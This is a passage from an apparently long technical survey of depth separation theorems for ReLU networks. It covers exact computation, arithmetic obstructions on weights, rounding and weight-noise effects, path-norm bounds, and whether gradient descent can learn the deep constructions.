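The tiny cubes make the target very steep, because each copying step can multiply its Lipschitz constant by up to 4/r. Safran stretches the input space to bring the Lipschitz constant down to at most 1. This changes neither the size of any network nor its error, but it moves the inputs out to a distance of 2^(Θ((k−1)d³)) from the origin, where Θ means that the exponent lies between two constant multiples of (k−1)d³.

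Stretching can therefore move the large number from one place to another but cannot remove it. To compare constructions, Safran uses the quantity

radius × Lipschitz constant ÷ range,

where the radius is the largest distance of an input from the origin and the range is the difference between the target's highest and lowest values. Stretching the inputs by a factor a multiplies the radius by a and divides the Lipschitz constant by a. Multiplying the target by b multiplies both the Lipschitz constant and the range by |b|. The quantity stays the same in both cases.

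| Target | Radius | Lipschitz constant | Range | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ^k on [0,1] | 1 | 2^k | 1 | 2^k |
| Δ^k stretched to [0, 2^k] | 2^k | 1 | 1 | 2^k |
| Safran's hierarchy, k = 3 | 2^(Θ(d³)) | Θ(1) | 1 | 2^(Θ(d³)) |
| Safran's exact separation of depths 4 and 3 | √d | at most 2√d | 1 | at most 2d |

Telgarsky's construction and Safran's hierarchy both have an exponential scale. The last row is a separate theorem about exact computation and does not bound approximation error. Eldan and Shamir's distribution has unbounded support, but nearly all of its probability lies within a polynomial distance of the origin, and the target's Lipschitz constant is also polynomial.

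Safran's hierarchy avoids the barrier because its inputs are exponentially large. Vardi and Shamir's argument applies only when nearly all the inputs lie in a box whose side is polynomial in d, and for large d such a box contains none of Safran's inputs. The target and distribution satisfy the other relevant conditions. With a radius of 2^(d³) and a Lipschitz constant of 1, rounding takes more than d³ bits per coordinate. For d = 100, that is over a million bits rather than a few dozen.

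It is an open question whether a hierarchy needs such a scale. For k ≥ 4, reducing the radius to a polynomial while keeping the other properties would prove new lower bounds for threshold circuits. Safran suggests starting by separating depth 4 from depth 3, where the barrier does not apply. An exponential separation between these depths, with a polynomial radius and Lipschitz constant, would not by itself settle any of the major circuit problems.

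## Exact computation and discrete inputs

Safran's hierarchy and Telgarsky's theorem both bound an average error. Exact computation is stricter and requires the network to equal its target at every point of the domain. Lower bounds for exact computation are often easier to prove, because one wrong value rules a network out, but they leave open whether a small network can approximate the target closely.

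If the inputs are n bits, the domain has only 2^n points, so counting bends on an interval no longer applies. One hidden layer can compute any function on this domain. With r(z) again standing for max(0, z), fix a string s of n bits and let D(x) be the number of positions in which x differs from s. Each position contributes either xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ, so D is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The node r(1 − D(x)) equals 1 at s and 0 at every other string, so a weighted sum of 2^n such nodes, one per string, can compute any target function. The remaining question is how far extra layers can reduce the number of nodes.

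### A product of n constants

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, answer this for a product

P(x) = θ₁(x₁) · θ₂(x₂) · … · θₙ(xₙ),

in which each bit xᵢ selects one of two nonnegative constants. In their main example, θᵢ(0) is 1 and θᵢ(1) is the square root of the i-th prime. For n = 2, the four outputs are 1, √2, √3 and √6.

A deep network multiplies in one factor per layer. If a is the product so far and M is at least as large as any value the product can reach, the next product is

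r(aθᵢ(0) − Mxᵢ) + r(aθᵢ(1) − M(1 − xᵢ)).

The first ReLU gives aθᵢ(0) when xᵢ is 0, the second gives aθᵢ(1) when xᵢ is 1, and each is off otherwise. The construction uses n hidden layers of two nodes each, or depth n + 1 if the output layer is counted, as Krishnan and Mossel count it. The formula uses xᵢ at layer i, so it assumes that every layer is connected directly to the inputs. Without such connections, three more nodes per layer are enough, because the network can encode the unused bits in one number and extract them one at a time.

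### Counting paths

Any network of depth d and width w that computes P exactly must satisfy w^d = Ω(2^n), meaning that w^d is at least a constant times 2^n. This lower bound holds for arbitrary real weights, provided that the 2^n outputs are linearly independent over the rationals. That is, no sum of them with rational coefficients is zero unless every coefficient is zero. Abram Besicovitch proved in 1940 that the square roots in the example have this property.

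For a fixed input, every ReLU is either on and passes its value along unchanged, or off and outputs 0. The network's output is therefore a sum over paths that run from an input bit or one of the constants to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if its starting value is 1 and all its ReLUs are on, and 0 otherwise.

The products of weights do not depend on the input. Every output is thus the sum of some subset of one fixed list of numbers, with one number per path. Numbers built in this way from a list of K numbers span at most K dimensions over the rationals. The outputs of P span 2^n dimensions, so the network must have at least 2^n paths. With n inputs and d − 1 hidden layers of w nodes, the number of paths is

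(n + 1)w^(d−1) + w^(d−2) + … + w + 1,

which is of order w^d when w is at least n, as Krishnan and Mossel assume.

The argument depends on independence. A large number of different outputs would not be enough, since the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + … also takes 2^n different values but needs no hidden layer.

For n = 100, the path count shows that a network with four hidden layers needs more than ten million nodes per layer, and one with ten needs at least 646. These bounds are close to the best possible. A network with l hidden layers can compute P exactly by splitting the bits into l blocks, one per layer. Each layer has one node for every setting of its block, and the function D from above switches off all but the correct one. This takes 2^(n/l) nodes per layer, plus at most n more to carry the unread bits, which is about 34 million nodes per layer for l = 4 and at most 1,114 for l = 10.

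The triangle wave Δ^k has the same trade-off, since l layers of 2^(k/l) nodes compute it. Paths and affine pieces both multiply from layer to layer, so both counts give a bound exponential in the number of layers. With either count, adding a layer reduces the width bound only polynomially. *Every Layer Counts* points out that the path bound does not separate any two fixed depths.

### Infinite precision

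We can combine the number of pieces with areas to bound the L1 error, but counting paths gives no error bound. Rounding every output of P to a hundred decimal places barely changes the outputs, but it makes them all rational, so together they span a single dimension over the rationals.

P is easy to approximate. Its logarithm is a weighted sum of the bits, so the only nonlinear step is applying the exponential function to that sum. For the first hundred primes, the logarithm lies between 0 and 253. A single hidden layer of fewer than 1,000 ReLUs can approximate the exponential on that range with a relative error below 1%, and so approximates P at all 2^100 inputs. But a network with one hidden layer needs more than 10^28 nodes to compute P exactly.

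Requiring greater accuracy does not make P hard to compute again. Krishnan and Mossel point to a 2002 theorem of William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington, which implies that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the first N bits of P with size polynomial in n and N.

One might hope to avoid the issue with a target whose output is a single bit. But that would settle open problems about threshold circuits. Suppose a threshold gate with whole-number weights outputs 1 when a weighted sum z of bits is at least 0. Since z is a whole number,

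r(z + 1) − r(z)

equals 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z ≤ −1, so two ReLUs replace the gate exactly. Whole-number weights with polynomially many bits are enough for any threshold gate. A threshold circuit of polynomial size therefore becomes a ReLU network of polynomial width and at most twice the depth.

So if no ReLU network of polynomial width and a given depth can compute an explicit Boolean function, no polynomial-size threshold circuit of half that depth can either. Nobody has proved such a lower bound for threshold circuits even at depth 3. Krishnan and Mossel suggest looking for outputs that remain independent, in a measurable sense, after rounding to polynomially many bits. They note that this would be at least as hard as proving a new lower bound for threshold circuits.

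### Exact representation with unlimited width

A wide enough network with one hidden layer can compute any function of bits exactly, but this isn't true for functions of real numbers. For example, the function max(0, x, y) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. The output of a node in the first hidden layer bends along an entire line, by the same amount everywhere on it, and adding up such outputs never produces a bend that stops partway. So no network with one hidden layer can equal max(0, x, y), even in a small region around the origin.

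In 2005, Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved that every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms of the form ±max(ℓ₀, …, ℓ_d), where each ℓᵢ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If width is unlimited, a network that computes the maximum of d + 1 numbers can therefore be turned into one that computes any such function with the same number of hidden layers.

The obvious method is a knockout tournament. One hidden layer computes the maximum of two numbers as

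max(a, b) = r(a) − r(−a) + r(b − a),

and each further layer halves the number of candidates, so n numbers take ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu, Marco Di Summa and Martin Skutella conjectured that no network can do it with fewer. The first open case was five numbers with two hidden layers.

That case turned out to be false. In 2025, Egor Bakaev and colleagues found a network with two hidden layers for five numbers and used it to reduce the depth for n numbers to ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1. In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026), Rueß, Averkov and colleagues reached ten numbers in the summer and twelve by September.

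Rueß and colleagues used a computer to search functions of the form max(A, B), where A and B are each a sum of pairwise maxima. The maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so they averaged every candidate over all orders and compared functions only on sorted inputs, where a pairwise maximum is the later of the two inputs. The search becomes a finite system of linear equations, which they solved exactly in rational numbers. They conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough.

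In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can exactly compute any continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs. The paper contains two proofs, and the proof checker Lean has verified that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any n numbers. Since one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, the result settles how much depth is needed when width is unlimited.

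### Cutting up a simplex

The proofs translate functions into polytopes. Each polytope Q corresponds to the function h_Q(x), the largest value of q·x over all points q in Q. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to the simplex whose corners are the n unit vectors. Adding every point of one polytope to every point of another adds their functions, and taking the convex hull of their union gives the maximum of their functions. One hidden layer can produce segments and add them into parallelepipeds, and a second can produce pyramids over those.

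Cutting a polytope costs no depth. If a flat cut divides Q into Q₁ and Q₂ with common face F, then h_Q + h_F = h_Q₁ + h_Q₂. For example, a triangular prism can be cut into a tetrahedron and a pyramid over a parallelogram. The prism is the sum of a triangle and a segment, so the cut gives

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + r(x₄ − x₁) + max(x₂, x₃, x₄) − max(x₄, max(x₂, x₃) + r(x₄ − x₁)).

For the inputs 3, 1, 2 and 5, the right-hand side is 3 + 2 + 5 − 5 = 5. The last term is the pyramid, which takes two hidden layers, and each of the other terms involves at most three numbers.

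The second proof by Brunck and colleagues does this in every dimension. They enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, shift it so that the coordinates of each point add up to 0, and cut it according to which coordinates are positive. For n = 3, the enlarged triangle splits into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. In general, the pieces with n − 1 positive coordinates are copies of the original simplex, and every other piece is a sum of lower-dimensional simplices.

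They then write a weighted combination of these pieces as a signed combination of n!·2^(n−2) pyramids, apart from lower-dimensional overlaps. The simplex appears n! times in this combination, up to sign, so they divide by n!. The lower-dimensional terms reduce to maxima of fewer numbers, which they handle by induction on n.

### What the weights must look like

The division by n! points to a real restriction. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved in 2023 that the 2021 conjecture is true for networks with whole-number weights. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) describes the obstruction for two hidden layers in terms of parity. A certain whole number, calculated from the jumps in a function's slope, is even for every whole-number network with two hidden layers but equals 1 for the maximum of five numbers. For each fixed number K of hidden layers, Myrisiotis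 also gives an efficient procedure that takes any whole-number network with more than 2^K inputs and finds input values for which the network does not output the maximum.

Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert extended the obstruction to fractional weights in 2025. If a prime p divides none of the weights' denominators, a network needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. Computers usually store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2, so the bound applies with p = 3. With such weights, no network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, however wide it is. The construction of Bakaev and colleagues uses three hidden layers, and the tournament uses four.

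It is still only partly known how much division is necessary. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, asks for the smallest whole number m such that a whole-number network with two hidden layers can compute m times the maximum. For the maximum of six numbers m is 2, and for seven it is either 2 or 6.

### The price of two layers

Removing layers can greatly increase the number of nodes needed. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplified the general construction for the maximum of N numbers to a first layer of order N² nodes and a second layer of 2^(O(N log N)) nodes. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 nodes in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament of pairwise maxima uses 31 ReLUs in four hidden layers.

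These widths are upper bounds, and special constructions can need far fewer nodes. For six numbers, Zimmermann's formula gives 315,872 nodes in the second layer. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network with 17 nodes in the first layer and 41 in the second. The first layer must have order N² nodes in any construction, but nobody has proved that the second layer must grow with N. It is not known whether two hidden layers of polynomial size can compute the maximum.

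Safran found a different function for which using one fewer hidden layer certainly requires exponential width. For every d ≥ 3, a network with three hidden layers, of widths at most a constant times d⁴, 2d and 1, computes this function exactly. Any network with two hidden layers that equals it throughout the cube (−1, 1)^d needs at least 2^(d−1)/d nodes in its first layer, which is more than 11 trillion for d = 50. Safran counts the output layer and calls this a separation of depth 4 from depth 3. The later theorem of Brunck and colleagues shows that some network with two hidden layers does compute the function.

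Call a point hard if no network with one hidden layer equals the target in any region around it. The argument uses the fact that the corner of max(0, x, y) is hard in this sense. If a network with two hidden layers computes the target, then at each hard point some node in the first layer must switch on or off. Otherwise the second layer could absorb the first near that point, as in the proof of the hierarchy, and the resulting network with one hidden layer would equal the target there.

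Safran starts from the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). It has a ridge along x_d = 0 that ends where the function reaches 0, including at each of the 2^(d−1) points whose last coordinate is 0 and whose other coordinates are each 1/(d − 1) or −1/(d − 1). A network with one hidden layer cannot produce a bend that stops, so all of these points are hard for it.

Half of them lie on the hyperplane x₁ = 1/(d − 1), so Safran shifts them as in the hierarchy until no hyperplane contains more than d of them. This gives the bound 2^(d−1)/d.

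Unlike the hierarchy, this separation involves no exponential scale. But the theorem covers only exact computation, so a much narrower network might still approximate the function well. The theorem also requires inputs from the whole cube, because the hard points lie inside it and a network on bits receives only the corners as inputs.

The same argument also does not extend to networks with two hidden layers. It would need points near which no such network, however wide, equals the target, and Brunck and colleagues proved that none exist.

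### Depth in transformers

Telgarsky has since studied depth in transformers, the networks behind current language models, using an argument that doesn't involve oscillations. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (2024), Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Telgarsky compare a transformer's layers with rounds of communication between many computers that each hold a small part of the data. They show that a constant number of layers can simulate a constant number of rounds, and vice versa. One of their tasks is to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol in a sequence, move to the symbol after it, and repeat this k times. About log₂ k layers are enough, because each layer can double the number of steps, so a thousand steps take roughly ten layers. Their proof that the depth must grow like log k, unless the transformer is very wide, assumes an unproved conjecture.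 Under this conjecture, computers with limited memory need a number of rounds that grows like log N to distinguish one cycle of N points from two cycles of N/2.

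## Weight size, noise and training

The theorems on depth assume exact arithmetic and allow weights of any size. They also do not show how to find the right weights. The triangle wave is difficult in all three respects because each application of Δ doubles small differences between inputs.

### Rounding the input

The slope of Δ^k is 2^k or −2^k, so an input error e can change the output by up to 2^k·e. At k = 20, the wave rises from 0 to 1 over slightly less than one millionth of the interval, so an input error of one millionth can change the output from 0 to 1. At k = 30, an interval two millionths long contains about 1,000 triangles. If a measurement gives x only to within one millionth, the best prediction of Δ^30(x) is very close to 1/2, and a network with no hidden layers can output that constant.

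Computers round their inputs too. The usual double-precision format stores 53 significant binary digits. Each application of Δ discards the leading digit, so an input between 1/2 and 1 has none left after about 53 steps. For example, the exact values of Δ^k(0.3) alternate between 0.8 and 0.4 from k = 2 onwards. But a computer stores 0.3 as the nearest multiple of 2^(−54), so the computed values reach 1 at k = 54 and stay at 0 from k = 55. The arithmetic is exact, so the only error is the initial rounding of about 10^(−17), which 54 doublings magnify to 0.2.

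Double precision limits how much of the theorem in Telgarsky's lecture notes a computer can reproduce. For L = 8, the target is Δ^66. Every double-precision number between 2^(−13) and 1 is a multiple of 2^(−65), and Δ^66 equals 0 at all of those multiples. The deep network therefore outputs 0 for every stored input above about 0.0001. For L = 7, the target Δ^51 still oscillates in double precision. The deep network needs 153 nodes to compute it, and the better piece count rules out seven-layer networks with up to 889 nodes, less than six times as many.

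Even after rounding, the gap in node count between deep and shallow networks can be much larger when the shallow network has fewer layers. A deep network computes Δ^50 with 150 nodes, while a network with a single hidden layer needs about 281 trillion nodes to get the L1 error below 1/16.

### Errors in the weights

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's network, which left it with far fewer pieces. However, Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out in 2014 that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of linear regions. Networks with exponentially many regions therefore occupy a positive, though possibly tiny, share of any bounded range of weights.

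The L1 bound can fail even when the network keeps all its linear pieces. Suppose every copy of Δ is 5% too tall. Wherever one copy outputs more than 1, the next copy outputs 0, and the output stays at 0 from then on. Each application removes about 4.8% of the remaining interval, so after 50 applications the output is 0 on about 91% of [0,1]. The graph still has at least as many pieces as Δ^50, but the zero function approximates it with an L1 error below 0.05. For a third of the interval to remain after k applications, each copy can be too tall by a fraction of at most about 1/k.

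If the copies are 5% too short instead, their slopes are 1.9 and −1.9, and the number of pieces grows like 1.9^k rather than 2^k. The growth is still exponential, but the corners move, so the peaks and troughs of the new wave soon stop lining up with those of the original.

### The price of large weights

In the 2015 note, Telgarsky remarked that the wave's exponentially large Lipschitz constant matters for statistics. One standard way to estimate how many training examples a class of functions requires is based on their Lipschitz constants, and for the wave it gives a number exponential in k. Another is based on the number of nodes and layers and gives a number polynomial in k. Telgarsky warned that analysis based on Lipschitz constants can inadvertently erase the benefits of depth.

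In July 2026, Nakhleh and Nowak proved a precise result of this kind. They measure a ReLU network by its path norm, which is computed by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products. The norm of a function at a given depth is the smallest path norm of any network of that depth that computes it, or the limit of such values if only a sequence of networks approaches the function. Width is unlimited. With one input and one hidden layer, this norm is the function's total change of slope, apart from a term for the straight-line part.

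They prove that, for functions on [−1, 1], extra layers can reduce the norm by at most half. They do this by tracking a quantity I(f), which is the total change of slope of f plus a term for each end of the interval that is at least as large as the slope there.

Applying a ReLU cannot increase I. If f rises through zero with slope s, the ReLU creates a bend of size s but flattens the stretch before the crossing. If that stretch reaches back to the start of the interval, it contributed at least s to I, because the size of the initial slope and the sizes of the later slope changes add up to at least s. If the stretch lies between two crossings, the slope of f changed there by at least the combined size of the two new bends.

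A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 also has an I no larger than the largest I among its terms. In the first layer, where the weight and bias are at most 1 in size, every straight line has I at most 2. So every function of norm at most 1 has I at most 2, at any depth. Since I is at least as large as the norm for one hidden layer, the theorem follows.

The norm of Δ^k is at least (2^k − 1)·2^k, however many layers the network has. For Δ^10, the total change of slope is about 2.1 million, so the norm is at least about 1.05 million.

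Nakhleh and Nowak trace the wave's oscillations to repeated stretching. As with the half-height triangle map, iteration produces no oscillations if the values stay between 0 and 1/2, where Δ only doubles its input. For any a up to 1/2, composing L copies of aΔ therefore gives

a(2a)^(L−1) · Δ,

which is a single triangle. With a = 1/6, which is small enough for aΔ to have norm at most 1, ten compositions leave a triangle 0.0000085 high. Oscillations multiply only when the slopes are steeper than 1, and the path norm multiplies those slopes from layer to layer.

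Other measures add the contributions of the layers instead of multiplying them. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) uses a norm of this type, in which each copy of Δ contributes 6. The weight decay penalty is also a sum over layers. The table gives the value of each measure for Δ^10.

| | One hidden layer | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,024 | 30 |
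| Sum of squared weights | about 4.2 million | about 220 |
| Sum of layer norms | about 2.1 million | 60 |
| Path norm | about 2.1 million | at least 1.05 million |

The measures differ so much because multiplying every weight in L layers by c multiplies the function by c^L but the sum of squares by only c². Nakhleh and Nowak argue that additive measures therefore understate how much stretching a network does. They cite a 2024 result by Parkinson and colleagues that several depth separations measured by width also hold when measured by the sum of squared weights. Weight decay penalizes that sum, so training with it does not remove the advantage of depth for these functions.

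The path-norm theorem is compatible with Telgarsky's, which limits the number of nodes in the shallow network but not the size of its weights. The path-norm theorem allows the shallow network any number of nodes, so it doesn't take into account the deep network's advantage in size.

With several inputs, the path norm still limits oscillation. Within the unit ball, the total change of slope along any line through the centre is at most twice the norm, whatever the network's depth. But depth can reduce the norm of a function of several inputs by more than half. For example, it makes the norm finite for the pyramids, whose norm is infinite with one hidden layer.

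### Pieces in ordinary networks

Hanin and Rolnick proved that networks with random weights and biases have far fewer pieces than the maximum. On a given interval, the average number of pieces is proportional to the number of nodes, regardless of how the nodes are divided into layers.

A node creates a bend where its incoming sum crosses a threshold set by its bias. Under the usual random initialization, the sum has a moderate slope, so it cannot cross a wide range many times within the interval. It therefore crosses a randomly placed threshold only a few times on average, and each node adds a few bends instead of multiplying the existing ones. In the triangle wave, by contrast, the slopes double with each copy, and each threshold is placed where every swing crosses it.

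To see whether training changes this, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks to test accuracies of 95% to 98% on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In each of six runs, they counted the pieces along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a random training image. At the start of training, the number of pieces was close to the number of nodes. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, staying within a small constant factor of its initial value for 20 passes through the data.

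A network with three hidden layers of 64 nodes therefore has about 192 pieces along a line at the start of training, while the maximum for that layout is 65³ = 274,625. They also mapped such a network on a plane through three training images and found about 40,000 regions, roughly the square of the number of nodes.

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, on regions in higher dimensions. There too, the average number of regions grows similarly in deep and shallow networks with the same number of nodes, and in some experiments the shallow networks had slightly more.

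The theorem applies during training only while the slopes and the spread of the biases stay moderate, and the experiments used small networks on an easy task. Depth can help even when the number of pieces is modest, since the deep networks in Eldan and Shamir's separation need only polynomially many along any line.

Training can also start from weights that already give the network exponentially many linear regions. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) proposes a way to set such weights and preserve this property during training.

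### When the details are too fine

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the average loss changes with that weight. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, showed that this gradient can vanish for targets that an efficient deep network can represent. Their main example is the Cantor set. It is built by removing the middle third of [0,1], then the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on for n rounds. Points in the 2^n remaining intervals have the label +1, and points in the gaps have the label −1.

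A deep network can fold the remaining intervals on top of one another, so a width of 10 and a depth of 2n + 1 are enough, while a network with a single hidden layer needs exponentially many nodes. How closely a shallow network can approximate the labels depends on where the negative examples lie. If many of them lie in the large gaps from the first few rounds, a shallow network can label those correctly. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, the network does little better than chance.

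In the second case, gradient descent fails at the first step. After n − 1 rounds, the remaining intervals have a total length of (2/3)^(n−1), so for large n a randomly initialized network is unlikely to have a bend inside any of them. If it has none, its output is linear in x on each interval, and so is the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. In each interval, the positive examples lie in the two outer thirds and the negative ones in the middle third. The two groups have the same total probability and the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly.

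For a network of depth 10 and width 100, 45 rounds are enough by the theorem's formula to make the gradient zero with at least 99% probability. Gradient steps on small random samples of the data would still move the weights, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is so flat around typical weights that these steps are very unlikely to find a good solution.

They also trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds, using 50,000 examples and a million steps of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, wide networks of depth 5 reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. When more of them lay in the smallest gaps, the accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell sharply. For another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the placement of the examples made no apparent difference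 to wide networks. The authors suggest that five rounds of that fractal produce too few regions to make the problem hard.

They conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network fails whenever the accuracy of shallow networks is exponentially close to chance. If this is true, depth can help refine a rough approximation, but gradient descent works only on targets that shallow networks can already roughly approximate.

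### Gradients on the triangle wave

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of this conjecture and applied the result to Telgarsky's wave. Their target f is +1 or −1 depending on whether the wave is above or below 1/2, and it alternates over 2^n equal intervals.

The gradient is so small because the contributions from neighbouring intervals nearly cancel. Let h(x) be the rate at which the network's output at x changes with a particular weight. At the start of training, when the outputs are small, the gradient for that weight is the average of f(x)h(x), up to sign. If h has Lipschitz constant K, its values at corresponding points of neighbouring intervals differ by at most K/2^n. Since f has opposite signs at those points, the average is at most K/2^(n+1) in absolute value. For n = 50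 and K = 1,000, that is less than 10^(−12).

The bound applies to every weight, so adding layers does not help as long as the initialization keeps K moderate. A deep network with the right weights would label every interval correctly, but the gradient gives almost no information about them.

The general theorem shows that if very wide networks with two hidden layers cannot do even slightly better than a constant output of 0, then gradient descent on a deep network of polynomial size barely reduces the loss in a polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes a fixed number of inputs, exact gradients over the whole input distribution and smooth activations in the trained network, so it doesn't formally cover the training of ReLU networks. Malach and colleagues expect it can be extended to them.

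It is harder to prove that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples, must fail. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that, with a suitable network and one example per step, it can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A general impossibility proof would therefore have to rely on unproved assumptions about computational hardness. Enlarging the gradients to a fixed length does not help in practice, because computers round such small gradients to practically zero.

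The theorem does not apply to targets that a shallow network can approximate even slightly. Malach and colleagues note that the targets of Eldan and Shamir, Safran and Shamir, and Daniely seem to have this property, and leave open whether deeper networks can learn these targets to high accuracy.

### A separation that gradient descent can learn

*Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) gave a positive answer for the indicator of a ball with a radius between 1 and 2. The stronger network has one hidden layer of nodes with S-shaped activation functions and clips the final weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. The weaker network has one hidden layer and no clipping.

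The hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, and gradient descent trains only the output node. For suitable input distributions that are the same in every direction, the stronger network reaches any accuracy ε with high probability. The numbers of nodes, examples and steps it needs are polynomial in 1/ε and the number of inputs, d.

They proved two lower bounds for the weaker network:

- For one distribution with a heavy tail, no algorithm that returns such a network achieves a squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴ in less than exponential time, because the network itself would need exponentially many nodes.
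- For another distribution, on a bounded region, standard gradient descent cannot get below a constant error without exponentially many steps. An accurate network would need exponential width or exponentially large weights, and gradient descent changes the weights too slowly to reach them.

Unlike the triangle wave, the indicator of a ball changes value only once along each ray from the centre. Most neighbouring examples therefore have the same label, and their contributions to the gradient don't cancel.

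This was the first proof that gradient descent can exploit a separation of this kind, and it covers a target on which Safran and Shamir had already seen deeper networks do better in experiments. But training reduces to a problem with a single node, and the extra depth consists of one clipping operation, so the proof does not show that gradient descent can learn useful hidden layers. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024) cites later papers on wide multilayer networks described by the distribution of their nodes, and on feature learning in three-layer networks.

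### How much data a kernel needs

An infinitely wide network that stays close to its random starting point learns in the same way as kernel regression, a classical method that combines fixed functions of the input. The kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Ganguli and Constantinescu placed the wave Δ^L on a circle and compared this method with the best possible one for learning the wave from noisy examples.

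The kernel favours smooth functions and penalises a component of frequency q in proportion to q². The main frequency of Δ^L is 2^(L−1), so its penalty grows like 4^L. A kernel with more layers changes this only by a constant factor. The best possible method can instead exploit the fact that a small deep network computes the wave. For the class of functions computed by networks of that size and norm, it needs at most about L⁴ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

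Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that the kernel method needs at least on the order of 4^L examples, which is about 810 times L⁴ at L = 12. The requirement is exponential, but 4^L overstates it because their proof uses a lower bound on the error that holds only for much larger samples.

Penalizing the average squared slope is a simpler method with nearly the same bias toward smoothness. It returns a bent line with at most one bend per example, so the piece and triangle counts apply to it. It needs at least 2^18 (about 262,000) examples to get an L1 error below 1/16 on Δ^20. For a fixed accuracy and noise level, a number of examples proportional to 2^L is also enough, because each of the 2^L pieces then contains enough examples to locate it. The standard error bounds give the same rate for the neural tangent kernel. With 2^L in place of 4^L, the number of examples the kernel needs overtakes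 L⁴ after L = 16 instead of L = 4.

The comparison concerns the information in the data, not training, so the best possible method may search through every network in the class, however long that takes. For instance, someone who knows the target is one of the waves Δ^1 to Δ^20 can identify it from a modest number of examples by trying all twenty, whereas gradient descent does not work through a list of candidates.

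In their experiments, Ganguli and Constantinescu could not train any network to recover the wave once L reached about 5. They varied depth, width and activation, added skip connections, and tried several optimizers. Every run ended with a squared error of about 1/12, which is what always guessing 1/2 would give.

They therefore tested the gap between networks and kernels on a different target, the parity of four bits out of 30. With 10,000 examples, a network with one hidden layer of 512 nodes reached an error of about 3 × 10^(−7), while the kernel method's error was about 1, no better than guessing the average. On smooth cosine waves, the kernel method was competitive with the network and often more accurate. The parity experiment supports the claim that trained networks can far outperform this kernel, but it is not evidence for the benefit of depth, because a single hidden layer was enough.
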